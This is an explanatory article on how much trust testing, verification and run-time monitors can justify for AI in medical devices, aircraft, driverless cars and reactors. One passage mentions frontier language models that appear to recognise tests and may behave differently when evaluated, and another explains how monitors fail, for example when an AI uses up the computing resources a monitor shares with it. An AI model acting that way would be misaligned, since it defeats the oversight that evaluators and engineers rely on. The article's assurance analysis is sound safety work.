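An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening appointment. This measure matters most here because it includes the cancers that screening missed, so a procedure that saved work by overlooking tumours would produce more of them. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and there were 12% fewer interval cancers per woman screened, though the statistical uncertainty for the cancer result runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore supports the claim that the AI procedure is not much worse on this measure, but does not establish whether it is better.

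The design explains why a fallible model could do so well. When the score was low, one person read the images instead of two, so a cancer would be missed only if both the AI and that reader were wrong. Images with a high score, which most needed two readers, still got both. The researchers also measured the whole procedure, including the readers. This is more useful than an accuracy score for the software alone, because the results already include the effect of any tendency of the single reader to trust a low score too much.

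The trial did not show that fewer women die of breast cancer. Showing that would take many more years and perhaps more participants. Some of the 76 additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, so some women may have had treatment they did not need. All the participants lived in one part of Sweden, and the researchers used one AI product with experienced radiologists. A clinic with different machines, a different population or less experienced staff cannot assume it would get the same results. The trial also does not support letting AI read low-scoring scans without a radiologist, since at least one radiologist read every woman's scans.

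### A sepsis alert outside its makers' tests

By contrast, hundreds of hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis before outsiders had published much about its accuracy. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. The model came from Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, and it calculated each patient's risk from the record every few minutes.

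In 2021 Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that they had tested the model on more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not 76% to 83% of the time. At Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. In just 183 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (7%), the model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time.

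Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. That is a fair objection to the threshold they used, but changing the threshold would not change the 63%. A later Michigan study (Kamran et al., 2024) suggests that much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data that existed because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but only 53% of the time when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The developers had tested the model for recognising sepsis, but hospitals bought it for early warning, which in the FDA's terms is a different context of use.

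Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. That year the FDA issued guidance, since revised, under which software that predicts sepsis counted as a medical device. In April 2024 it authorised one such product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Other sepsis alerts have looked better in use. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported that at five hospitals using a system called TREWS, patients with sepsis died less often if staff responded to the alert within three hours. The study was not a randomised trial, so the difference may partly reflect better staffing on the wards that responded quickly.

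The Swedish team knew before wide use how its system performed when its intended users worked with it, whereas most hospitals using the sepsis model had only the developer's figures. None of the three grading schemes would have shown this difference. A sepsis predictor and a well-tested stroke tool can have the same class and category.

### Devices built on generative AI

The FDA and the EU both start from what the manufacturer intends a product to do, and neither has a separate risk class for devices that use generative AI. A general chatbot is usually not a medical device, even if people describe their symptoms to it, because its maker does not intend it for diagnosis. A company that puts the same model into a product for diagnosing strokes has made a medical device and is responsible for all of it, including a language model that another company trained and may update.

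The FDA's outside advisers on digital health discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and their use in mental health a year later. By the second meeting, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device to treat a mental illness. EU medical device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa, the second of its four main risk classes. The software is in Class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A device that needs an outside body's approval will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements once they apply.

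Manufacturers have less guidance for large language models and generative AI than for other machine learning, because ISO excluded these models from ISO/TS 24971-2. Manufacturers must still follow the ISO 14971 cycle, but they have to work out for themselves what a hazard analysis of open-ended text should contain.

The intended purpose is also harder to keep fixed. Suppose the maker of the stroke tool adds a language model that summarises the patient's history for the specialist. The summary informs clinical management, which is Category II for a critical condition. If one summary ends with "findings suggest a blocked artery, recommend clot removal", it moves up two rows in the regulators' matrix, even though nobody has changed the software. The maker can reduce this risk by having the model fill in set fields, such as current medicines and the time of the first symptoms, each with a link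 to the supporting entry in the record. This gives up some of the language model's flexibility, but the maker can test the summary and the specialist can check it in the few minutes available.

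## How much trust testing can justify

The maker of the stroke tool could not work out from the medical schemes how many scans to test it on. The maker can use basic statistics to calculate a minimum from the failure rate it wants to claim and how confident it wants to be in that claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Engineers want the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, so they set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

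(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. For a function that runs continuously, n is the number of hours rather than the number of trials.

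| Claim | A requirement of this size | Failure-free testing needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 per demand | The least strict SIL 3 function, used on demand | 3,000 demands | A month at 100 demands a day |
| 10^-5 per hour | A "major" aircraft failure | 300,000 hours | 34 years for one unit, or four months for 100 units |
| 10^-9 per hour | A "catastrophic" aircraft failure | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years for one unit, or 342 years for 1,000 units |

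These times assume that the units run day and night. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the amount of testing by only about half, but each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires ten times as much. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the 10^-3 claim needs roughly 4,700 demands. If the developers fix the cause, they have a new component and, strictly, have to start counting again.

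### Why testing cannot reach 10^-9

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show, before software enters service, that it meets a target like 10^-9 failures per hour. They did not consider the target absurd. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure.

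Their analysis starts with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t0 hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours is then:

P(no failure for another t hours) = t0 / (t0 + t)

If a system has run for t0 hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is one half when t equals t0. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would have to watch the system run for a billion hours without failure.

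Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In data from one command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from outside the test. If a developer's methods have succeeded on all n previous projects, and we start from no prior opinion, the probability that they will succeed on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten projects. Running two programs written by separate teams helps, but in experiments such programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining all this evidence supports a stronger claim than testing alone, though in their view still far short of 10^-9.

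Very reliable software exists, and the service records of thousands of copies can prove it. The argument is over how much anyone can know about reliability before those records exist. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that *IEC 61508* highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4, although another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

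Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argued that if the evidence supports only limited confidence in a flight control system, the people who decide whether to accept the risk should know it. They rejected the conclusion some engineers had drawn from the 1993 paper, that they should stop asking for numbers and rely on good practice. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as 10^-4 per demand, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Fast computers can now simulate far more tests than in 1993. When they do, the main doubt shifts from the number of tests to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

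### What prior confidence is worth

Engineers usually have some beliefs about a component before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine those beliefs with the test results, but it normally requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify probabilities that detailed, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on them.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. An assessor might state only that they are 90% confident the component meets its design goal. The method then considers every detailed opinion consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived the result for driverless cars. For a test with no failures, it is:

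confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here ε is the failure rate the designers aimed for, θ is the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it, and p is the higher failure rate the assessor wants to rule out.

The designers of a reactor trip system might aim for one failure in 10,000 demands. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that they met this goal, and wants 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, out of 1,000 such systems, 900 would fail exactly once in 10,000 demands on average, and the other 100 would fail very slightly more than once in 1,000. If each system faced 830 test demands, about 828 of the 900 good ones would pass without a failure (0.9999^830 = 92%), and so would about 44 of the 100 bad ones (0.999^830 = 44%). A system that passes therefore has an 828/872, or 95%, chance of being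 good.

The bad trips in this example are only slightly worse than acceptable, because those are the hardest to catch by testing. If they failed once in 100 demands, hardly any would pass all 830 tests.

| Prior confidence that the trip meets its goal | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| None stated (rule of three) | 3,000 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the testing by almost three quarters, while an assessor who starts at even odds has to test slightly more than the rule of three requires. The comparison is loose because the rule of three limits how often a bad component would pass, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that this component is good.

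With this method, no number of successful tests will support a claim stricter than the design goal. Failures also greatly increase the amount of testing needed. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a fleet of driverless cars with 43 deaths on record needs 79 billion miles to support a claim that takes 5 billion under the classical method. After such failures, the worst case is that any car meeting the goal is almost perfect, so each death is strong evidence that these cars do not meet it.

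The most important question is what justifies the 90% prior confidence. For a short conventional program, an assessor can point to similar programs that passed the same checks and later proved reliable. Trained models have no such record, and inspecting them adds little evidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest basing the prior confidence on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. An assessor who simply feels 90% sure of a neural network could use the same formula and get an equally precise answer without any evidence to support it.

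### Counting driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, US road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

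Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a company would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same hundred cars roughly 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety through test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

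The 275 million miles required changes with how confident the assessor is before testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident would need 476 million.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly covered the RAND distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

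| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

#### How Waymo built the human baseline

The baseline comes from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them for a comparison. Crash rates vary between neighbourhoods, so Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

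The injury baseline also includes an adjustment for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which the US road safety regulator estimates make up 32% of injury crashes. The adjustment raises the human rate by almost half, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag figures have no such adjustment and show the same 82% reduction.

Waymo's driving still differs from the human baseline in some ways. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of its cities gets much snow, and the baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

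According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, so both could be right, but a good average does not guarantee a good result in every city.

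#### What the miles say about deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human traffic would produce about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of the RAND minimum, and one death, whoever was at fault, would raise that minimum to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison for taxis on city streets because it includes freeways, lorries and motorcycles.

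The figures for serious crashes are the best available clue about deaths. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the human baseline. Deaths would probably be lower too, unless those few crashes are unusually deadly. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This also suggests fewer deaths, but it relies on Waymo's simulation of how everyone else would have reacted.

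The data are strong evidence that Waymo's fleet, on those streets, has injured fewer people than average human drivers would have. They are weaker evidence about the safety of the cars' current software, because Waymo combines miles from many releases. The evidence also arrived only after the cars were carrying passengers. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether a release is safe enough, and uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

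### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble real use, that the trials are independent, and that the component stays the same. Engineers can come close to meeting all three conditions for a pressure trip, but each is harder to meet for a trained model.

#### Test cases that resemble real use

Suppose a runway detector misses one runway in 10,000 in ordinary conditions and one in ten under fresh snow. Its makers test it on 3,000 approaches in a mild region, where one approach in 10,000 has fresh snow. Its true failure rate there is about 1.1 in 10,000, so it will probably pass every test, and its makers will correctly claim a failure rate there below one in 1,000.

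An airline then uses the detector further north, where 2% of approaches are snowy:

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0021

The failure rate is now 19 times higher and twice the claimed limit, although nobody has changed the model and 98 approaches in 100 are the same as before. The other 2 are in snow, and they account for 95% of the misses. Researchers call such a change in conditions *distribution shift*. The original test most likely included no snowy approaches, so it could not have revealed the weakness. Testing 50 approaches in snow would almost certainly expose it, whereas testing 30,000 more in the mild region would barely help.

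Developers of some frontier language models have reported signs that the models recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even realistic test questions may not reveal how it behaves in use.

#### Independent trials

If the detector's errors depend mainly on features of the airport, such as its markings and the colour of the surrounding ground, 3,000 approaches to 30 airports are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. By the rule of three, a perfect score then shows only that the detector makes errors at fewer than about one airport in ten.

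Statisticians can allow for some dependence between test results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference with a second unknown, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. The assessor must also state and justify their confidence that results depend on each other in this way.

#### An unchanged model

After a one-line correction to a conventional program, a reviewer can often show which functions the change could affect. But retraining a neural network can change all of its parameters, so a network that gets better in snow may make new errors in rain. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that a bad fix to ordinary software could do unlimited damage to its reliability.

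Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's driving record carries over to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles that support its claim. An assessor who is certain the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor had strong confidence that the old version met its design goal, but is only 80% sure that the new version is at least as good.

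#### Knowing what counts as a failure

This arithmetic depends on people recognising failures and recording them correctly. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a program that monitors a driverless car and intervenes when it classifies a planned manoeuvre as unsafe. If the program brakes and no accident follows, engineers can't tell from the outcome whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and they may get it wrong.

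A log may also record that the monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or did nothing when it should have acted. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they make pessimistic assumptions about the missing detail. Recording the type of each failure from the start is a much cheaper remedy than more test driving.

### What a generalisation bound proves

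EASA asks aircraft developers for generalisation bounds, which hold with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the random choice of training examples. These bounds apply only to new examples from the same source as the training examples, so a bound calculated from images of airports in mild weather does not cover images of snowy airports.

The rule of three gives a bound of this kind for a finished model. If the model makes no errors on 50,000 fresh, independent images, its error rate is below 0.006% with 95% confidence, however many adjustable numbers it has. Bounds based on training images are much looser because the developers chose the model to fit those images, so the mathematics has to allow for all the other models that training could have produced.

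Reusing a test set causes a milder version of the same problem. If developers try 20 versions of a detector on the same images and keep one with a perfect score, that score may be due to luck. To allow for 20 attempts, they should replace the 3 in the rule of three with about 6.

Researchers have tightened the bounds for large networks. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy trained networks with hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers to sort handwritten digits into two groups. Their bounds guaranteed error rates of at most roughly 16% to 22%, when the measured rate was about 3%. This improved on earlier bounds above 100%, but a developer who needs one error in 1,000 learns far more from a fresh test set.

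### What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given range, instead of testing only a sample of those inputs.

Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose a unit calculates 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so it is always positive. The verifier can therefore treat the unit as a plain weighted sum and pass the range on to the next layer. If the range included both negative and positive values, the unit could output either zero or the sum, and the verifier might have to examine both cases. Fifty such units can produce 2^50 combinations, about a million billion. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by using approximations, but if an approximation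 is too rough, the proof fails even when the condition is true.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues verified networks for an experimental drone collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that within a stated range of distances a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. This is useful safety evidence because the condition describes a real hazard and covers a whole range of flight situations.

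Nobody can write a comparable condition for a camera image, because no formula defines which pixel values show a runway. Researchers therefore usually prove *local robustness*, meaning that the network's answer stays the same for every small change to one particular image. By 2022, verifiers could prove this for some image networks with millions of adjustable numbers, provided the changes were tiny.

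Another method, randomised smoothing, works for networks of almost any size. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it on ordinary colour photographs in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For 49% of them, the answer was correct and, with high probability, guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the image up to a certain size. Spread evenly over a photograph, a change of that size would alter each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

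A network can be locally robust and still unsafe. One that always answers "no runway" is perfectly robust, because no change to the image will alter its answer. A proof of local robustness also applies only to images very similar to the ones that someone checked. Fog, snow or a different camera angle changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a proof for a clear image of a runway does not cover the same runway in fog.

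Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. A proof about a network with 32-bit numbers may not hold for the 8-bit version on the aircraft. Even the collision-avoidance proof assumes that the five inputs are correct. If a faulty sensor reports that the approaching aircraft is far behind, the network may output "clear of conflict" without violating anything the researchers proved.

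## Safeguards that reduce the trust placed in the AI

If tests support a claim of one error in 1,000 demands but the hazard requires a rate of no more than one in 100,000, the developers can add components that catch the model's errors instead of making the model a hundred times better. The system as a whole must still meet the high level, but the model may only need to meet a lower one.

### A monitor and a backup

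In the usual arrangement, a complex component such as a neural network proposes an action, and a simple monitor checks whether the action would take the system outside safe limits. If so, a switch gives control to a backup that performs less well but can be verified by engineers. Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running system and return to the old version if the new one malfunctioned. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces its spread to aircraft and spacecraft, where engineers call it *run-time assurance*.

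The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a network flies a drone at 20 metres per second inside a fixed boundary, and the backup can slow the drone by 4 metres per second every second. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the drone covers 10 metres before it starts to slow and another 50 while it stops. The monitor must switch to the backup at least 60 metres from the boundary. At 10 metres per second, 17.5 metres is enough. The drone will stay inside the boundary however badly the network flies it, provided that the position, the speed and the braking figure are correct.

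Engineers normally verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that step with checks during operation. For the drone, a computer would simulate the network's next command followed by a full stop. If the simulated drone stops inside the boundary, the real drone carries out the command and stores the stopping sequence. If not, it follows the last sequence that passed. This means the backup can also be a neural network. In simulations, Mehmood and colleagues kept groups of F-16s from colliding using neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Engineers still have to trust the checking program and its description of how the aircraft moves.

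ASTM International's standard F3269 describes run-time assurance for aviation. The first edition (2017) covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft in general. The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the assurance level that the hazard requires, but the complex function does not have to.

According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), the monitor needs trusted inputs and a specification that programmers can implement correctly, and no failure of the AI may disable it. If the monitor receives its images from the program that crops them for the neural network, that program must meet the level required of the monitor. The network could also stop the monitor from running by using up the processor time or memory on a computer it shares with the monitor.

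#### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used this pattern on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

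The system contains no AI and guards against a human pilot's mistakes, but it could guard against a neural network's mistakes in much the same way. Its developers ranked three requirements, from most to least important: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. They put avoiding collisions last because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting deliberate low flying. The system has an easier task than many monitors would, because the ground is mapped and does not move.

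### Splitting an ASIL

ISO 26262 lets car makers divide a safety requirement between two components and give each a lower safety integrity level than the original. Engineers call this *ASIL decomposition*.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. Engineers write the original level in brackets, as in B(D), because it still determines how they test the two components together. The limits on random hardware failures also stay the same.

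*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives three reasons to split a requirement: a component may be too complex for the high level, the work may cost too much, or somebody may have developed the component without following ISO 26262. Any of these could apply to a neural network. But the standard allows a split only if each of the two components can satisfy the original requirement by itself and they are sufficiently independent, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) summarises.

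The car that braked for the shadow of a bridge had an ASIL C safety goal of not braking hard without cause. If its designers add a conventional radar check and let the car brake hard only when the camera model and the radar both report an obstacle, either component can prevent unnecessary braking by itself. With a C + QM split, the radar check must meet the full ASIL C requirements, and the model needs only ordinary quality management.

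A steel bridge whose shadow misleads a camera may also mislead radar, because the bridge can reflect radar strongly. The camera and radar may therefore fail together even though they share no hardware or code, and inspecting them separately would not reveal this.

The arrangement also makes the car more likely to fail to brake for a real obstacle, since a miss by one sensor channel now prevents braking. Suppose each channel misses one in 1,000 obstacles, gives a false detection in one of every 1,000 clear situations, and fails independently of the others.

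| The car brakes when | Missed obstacles | Braking without cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two channels detect something | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Either of two channels detects something | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| At least two of three channels detect something | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Two channels can protect against one of the two hazards, but not both. A third channel helps with both, which is a reason for designs like BMW's two-out-of-three vote.

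#### Why a split with an AI component is contested

Supporters of splitting a requirement between an AI component and another channel rely on the channels being different. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) applies this decomposition to transformers, a widely used type of neural network, through redundancy and diversity. It cites earlier work in which a car checks during operation that its redundant subsystems are independent and different from each other.

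The first objection is to the condition that each component must satisfy the requirement alone. In a B + B split between two pedestrian detectors, the developers would have to show that each meets ASIL B, and ISO 26262 has no agreed way to show this for a trained model. The D + QM split avoids this problem because the model only has to meet QM. But the other component must then detect every pedestrian by itself, to ASIL D, and a car maker with such a component would have little need for the model.

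Independence is also hard to establish. Two networks from different suppliers may have been trained on similar images, or on labels that follow the same rules. Even with separate data, both may have difficulty detecting a person in a dark coat against a dark wall. Decomposition also doesn't cover performance insufficiencies, such as missing someone in fog. Splitting a requirement is therefore easiest to defend when a conventional component carries the whole original level. With two neural networks, the levels add up correctly but are little guide to how often both networks will miss the same person.

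### Multiplying the error rates

Suppose a runway detector gives a wrong position on one landing in 1,000. A conventional program checks each answer by looking for the runway's straight edges in the same camera image, and it misses one wrong answer in 100. In a million landings, the detector makes 1,000 errors and the monitor misses 10 of them. If the failures are independent:

P(uncaught error) = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

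Now suppose that 5% of the detector's errors happen when low sun shines into the camera, and that the glare blinds the monitor too. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. If c is the share of the detector's errors with such a cause, and m is the share of its other errors that the monitor misses:

P(uncaught error) = 0.001 × [c + (1 − c) × m]

With c = 0.05 and m = 0.01, about 60 errors in a million landings go uncaught, six times as many as before. Glare accounts for 50 of them, so a better monitor makes little difference.

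| Share of errors with a common cause | Uncaught per million landings if the monitor misses 1 other error in 100 | If it misses 1 other error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 11 |
| 5% | 60 | 51 |
| 10% | 109 | 101 |

With a 5% share, making the monitor ten times better at catching ordinary errors reduces the total number of uncaught errors by only 15%. Giving the monitor a different source of information could help far more. If it compared the detector's output with the aircraft's satellite-derived position and the surveyed position of the runway, glare would no longer affect it. It could then catch an error of fifty metres, though it might miss one of two metres.

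Engineers can do similar calculations for pairs of hardware channels, for which IEC 61508 gives a way to estimate the common-cause share, usually about 1% to 10%. They have no comparable figures for a neural network and its monitor, and ordinary testing won't supply them quickly. In 3,000 landings, the detector would make about three errors, and even with the 5% share, the monitor would have an 83% chance of catching all three. According to *GURU*, the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls is software faults shared by identical copies, and engineers guard against these faults by using different designs.

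Bloomfield and Rushby call it "simplistic" to multiply two failure rates of 10^-4 and claim 10^-8, because nobody can validate the independence behind the claim. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that assessors can multiply more safely if the monitor is simple enough to have no faults at all:

P(system failure) ≤ P(the AI errs) × P(the monitor contains a fault)

If assessors are 99% sure that the monitor is free of faults, the limit is 0.001 × 0.01, again one in 100,000. The two factors can be multiplied because a fault is either present or absent before the landing begins, whatever the weather. The limit holds even if a faulty monitor misses every error. But a "fault" here includes a mistake in the specification, such as failing to allow for glare. The argument could therefore apply to the drone's boundary monitor, whose whole task can be written as one equation, but not to a monitor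 that recognises runways, which will certainly make some mistakes.

### False alarms and unavailability

A monitor also stops some safe actions. Suppose a driverless car has the same error rates as the landing system, including the 5% common-cause share, and stops in its lane whenever the monitor rejects a planned manoeuvre. The monitor rejects one safe manoeuvre in 100. One uncaught error in ten causes a crash, and in one stop in 10,000 another vehicle hits the stationary car.

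| In a million manoeuvres | Original monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaught errors | 60 | 55 |
| Crashes from uncaught errors | 6 | 5.5 |
| Unnecessary stops | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Crashes from unnecessary stops | 1 | 2 |
| Total crashes | 7 | 7.5 |

The stricter monitor misses half as many ordinary errors but raises twice as many false alarms, and total crashes increase. Even with the original monitor, the car makes more than ten unnecessary stops for each error it catches. Passengers would complain about the stops long before anyone noticed the difference in crashes, and the company would face pressure to relax the monitor's limits.

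Adelard's nuclear report describes the same conflict. Narrow limits are easier to monitor, but they remove some of the benefit that justified using AI. The report distinguishes the region where the system is safe from the region where it is effective, since a robot that never moves is safe but not effective. The operating limits have to lie inside both regions.

Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. If the landing monitor is out of order for 1% of landings and the crew keeps using the detector, about ten more errors per million go uncaught, which equals the total in the independent calculation. The crew could stop using the detector whenever the monitor fails a self-test, which is safer but makes the landing system available less often.

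An AI system cannot always be switched off safely. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that ISO 26262 mainly assumes a vehicle is safe once a faulty function has shut down. That may be true of a car with an attentive driver, but a driverless car at 100 km/h still needs something to steer it. Its backup must be able to drive until the car reaches a safe stopping place.

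That backup may be hard to build. Adelard thinks a conventional system can seldom replace an AI component, because designers would have used the conventional system if it could do the job. It expects most handovers to go to a person, who will have difficulty catching the AI's errors in time. A backup with a smaller job is more realistic. For example, a program that can't drive across a city might still be able to bring a car to the hard shoulder.

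### Minimising trust in the AI

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that engineers should aim for the safe use of AI instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. It proposes that they treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and surround them with other components that check what they do. These safeguards, which are generally simpler than the AI, should form layers so that no single failure can cause an accident. Nuclear plants already use layered safeguards. The ordinary controls keep a reactor within its limits, a separate protection system shuts it down if they fail, and some plants have a simpler, hard-wired system in case the protection system also fails.

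Having conventional software check the AI's output works well when an answer is easier to check than to find. A model might search millions of possible flight routes, while a short program confirms that the chosen one clears the mountains and leaves enough fuel. Adelard gives the example of AI that proposes engineering designs. The AI could be worth using even if most of its proposals are useless, as long as conventional software reliably picks out a good one.

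#### Where the monitor needs to see

Perception is harder to check. A monitor can easily calculate whether a car will stay 30 metres behind the vehicle ahead, but it needs that vehicle's position to do so. In a driverless car, the position usually comes from a trained model. If the model misses a stationary lorry, a monitor that relies on the model's output will approve a route that the lorry is blocking. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that nobody can assure the accuracy of a learned model of the world.

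The landing monitor could use a surveyed runway position, but no database lists where pedestrians are standing. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor, each of which runs into this difficulty:

- An *environment monitor* checks that conditions are within the limits for which the developers designed the AI. A thermometer can do this for temperature, but judging whether an image is too dark or too unusual may itself take a trained model.
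- A *health monitor* looks for signs of trouble inside the AI, such as low confidence. The confidence figure usually comes from the model being checked, and Adelard warns against treating it as a probability.
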